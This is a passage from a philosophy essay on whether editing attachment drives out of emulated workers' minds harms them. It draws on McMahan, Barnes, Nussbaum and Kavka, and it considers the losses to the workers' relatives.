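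Solitary animals raise a doubt about the fourth premise. Adult tigers live mostly alone, and nobody thinks a tiger is worse off for having no friends. Montane voles seem to do well with much less company than prairie voles need. Perhaps friendship isn't good for tigers only because they can't understand it, whereas the edited accountant can. But suppose tigers had evolved human intelligence and kept their solitary habits. They could understand friendship and find it interesting without envying those who have it. If these tigers would be living well, then what is good for a creature depends on its emotional nature, and the edit has given the accountant a nature rather like theirs.

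Nussbaum's wording allows for this. She presents her ten capabilities as a list for human life, and for other animals she appeals to the dignity appropriate to the species. She also limits equal entitlements among humans to those who have human parents and are capable of some active striving. An emulation strives but has no biological parents. Nussbaum uses the condition to exclude people with no agency, such as those in a permanent vegetative state, so it would be unfair to treat it as a ruling on emulations. Still, we can't tell from her argument whether a changed mind keeps its old entitlements.

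### Worse off than what?

The intelligent tigers and the accountant may have similar emotions, but only the accountant once loved someone. McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, explains why that history might matter. He imagines a stroke that leaves the philosopher Bertrand Russell with about the mental life of a contented dog. A dog with that level of wellbeing may be flourishing, but Russell would be terribly unfortunate, even though he wouldn't know it. McMahan suggests that we judge how well off someone is partly by comparison with the levels of wellbeing his highest capacities once made possible.

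By that standard, the edited accountant is unfortunate too, though much less so than Russell, because she keeps her reason, her language and her career. This conclusion also depends on which theory of wellbeing one accepts. McMahan counts deep personal relationships among the goods a life can contain, but a strict hedonist could accept his comparison with the past and still conclude that the accountant had lost nothing, if her pleasures were as great as before.

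One might instead compare her with what is normal for human beings. McMahan rejects this standard with a story about a chimpanzee. Scientists give it the mind of a ten-year-old child, and brain damage later returns it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. It has suffered a serious misfortune, even though it is now normal for its species. He then supposes that chimpanzees with such minds breed until they outnumber the ordinary ones. By this standard, the ordinary chimpanzees would have become unfortunate, although nothing in their lives had changed.

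An employer could quickly bring about the same reversal by running a million edited copies. An emulated accountant who missed her sister would then be abnormal, because most emulations would love nobody. It is hard to believe that deleting attachment would stop being a loss just because it had become common. Grau disputes McMahan's case against species norms, however, arguing in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that McMahan's own framework should give species some role in judging deprivation.

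### Taking an edited worker's word for it

Philosophers of disability have argued for years about whether outsiders should believe disabled people who say they are fine. Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, defends the "mere-difference" view, that disability makes a person different but doesn't by itself make her worse off. She doesn't deny that disabled people often face disadvantages as things are. She trusts their testimony mainly because majorities have repeatedly dismissed what gay and transgender people, among others, said about their own lives, and were wrong in ways that did great harm. Barnes also cites evidence that non-disabled people are bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are.

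An edited accountant could make the same appeal. She might say that unedited people can't imagine being content without a sister's calls, so they assume she must be miserable or hollow. She would have a point, and we shouldn't dismiss her just because her life sounds bleak. But disabled people developed the mere-difference view themselves, often against the interests of powerful institutions, whereas the accountant's testimony serves the interests of the firm that edited her. The firm could have tried a thousand versions of the edit and kept the copy of her that complained least, and it can delete her if she changes her mind.

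*What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* formulates the opposing view more carefully, as the claim that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without it. On this view, whether the edit leaves an emulation worse off depends on the life the firm offers. An accountant with friends and a daily call would probably be worse off without attachment, but one who will spend years alone might not be.

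Even if losing attachment were a mere difference, the firm might have no right to cause it. Barnes (2014), in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability*, argues that the mere-difference view doesn't make it permissible to disable people. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* identifies two reasons she gives, the costs of the transition and a principle against interfering with others, and argues that they fail in several cases. The first could fail for an emulation. Someone who loses her sight has to relearn how to cook and cross the road, but the firm can edit the accountant between shifts, and the edit also removes any grief she might feel about it. That leaves the principle of non-interference, which protects the accountant only if she already exists and hasn't agreed to the edit.

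### Copies that start edited

A firm that wants to avoid interfering with anyone could leave the accountant alone, edit a saved file of her mind, and run new copies from the edited file. The accountant would go on playing cards. The copies would lack the drives from the start, so none would lose them while running. It is then much harder to say whether anyone is worse off.

One answer is that each copy continues the accountant's life. She remembers a childhood with her sister, and from her point of view she loved her sister yesterday and doesn't today. If so, editing the file is no better than editing a running copy. Another answer is that each copy is a new individual whose life starts when the firm first runs her. She remembers love but has never loved anyone herself, so she has lost nothing.

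On the second answer, it matters what the firm would otherwise have done. McMahan argues that causing an impaired individual to exist, when he would otherwise never have existed, doesn't affect him for the worse unless his life is worse than no life at all. If the firm would have run the same copy unedited, the edited copy has a complaint, because she could have had attachments. If it would have hired a different person's copies, or bought no more computing, she would not have existed at all. An employer could ensure that nonexistence was the only alternative by refusing to run unedited copies of anybody.

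This seems too easy. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree to have a child only because a rich man will pay them to hand it over as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would never have existed without the deal, so it is no worse off. Almost everyone still thinks the couple have done wrong. One explanation is that they created a person in order to deny that person what everyone is owed. Nussbaum, who would ban slavery even by voluntary contract, could make the same objection to a firm that creates workers who can't love. But she would first have to show that every person is owed attachment, and the example of the solitary tigers makes that doubtful.

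A second explanation is that the firm has some reason to run a thousand workers with good lives rather than a thousand different workers with worse ones, even if it owes this to no one. The argument then depends again on whether lives with play and attachment are better. The firm also has a reason to prefer the cheerful solitary accountant to an edited copy of the sociable one, since the solitary accountant's life already suits her.

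### The sister's loss

The accountant's sister also had something to lose, and nobody asked her about the edit. If the first scans destroy the brain, as Hanson expects, the emulation may be all she has left of the accountant. When the sister calls at six, the emulation answers courteously and remembers every summer they spent together. But friendship in Finnis's sense requires each of them to want the other's good, so the edit ended theirs, even if the calls continue.

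The firm could soften this by having the accountant act as warmly as before. The sister might never notice, and a hedonist would then have to say that she was no worse off. But she would be a little like the people on the experience machine, since she would falsely believe that the accountant loved her. Desire theories also count this as a loss, because she wants the accountant to love her, not just to sound as if she does.

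A child would lose more, because a child can't treat the change as losing one friend among several. If the accountant had a young daughter and the editor left CARE alone, the accountant might still attend to the girl's fevers and homework. But the daughter would also want her mother to be glad to see her and to miss her when she was away. A partner could at least leave, though the accountant would still look and talk like the woman he married, and she wouldn't mind if he went.

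These losses are much smaller when an unedited accountant is still running. The sister keeps the relationship she had, and the edited copies are strangers who still know facts about her, such as her birthday. The edit may even spare both sides some trouble. If a thousand copies loved her and each wanted to talk to her for half an hour every day, the calls would take 500 hours a day.
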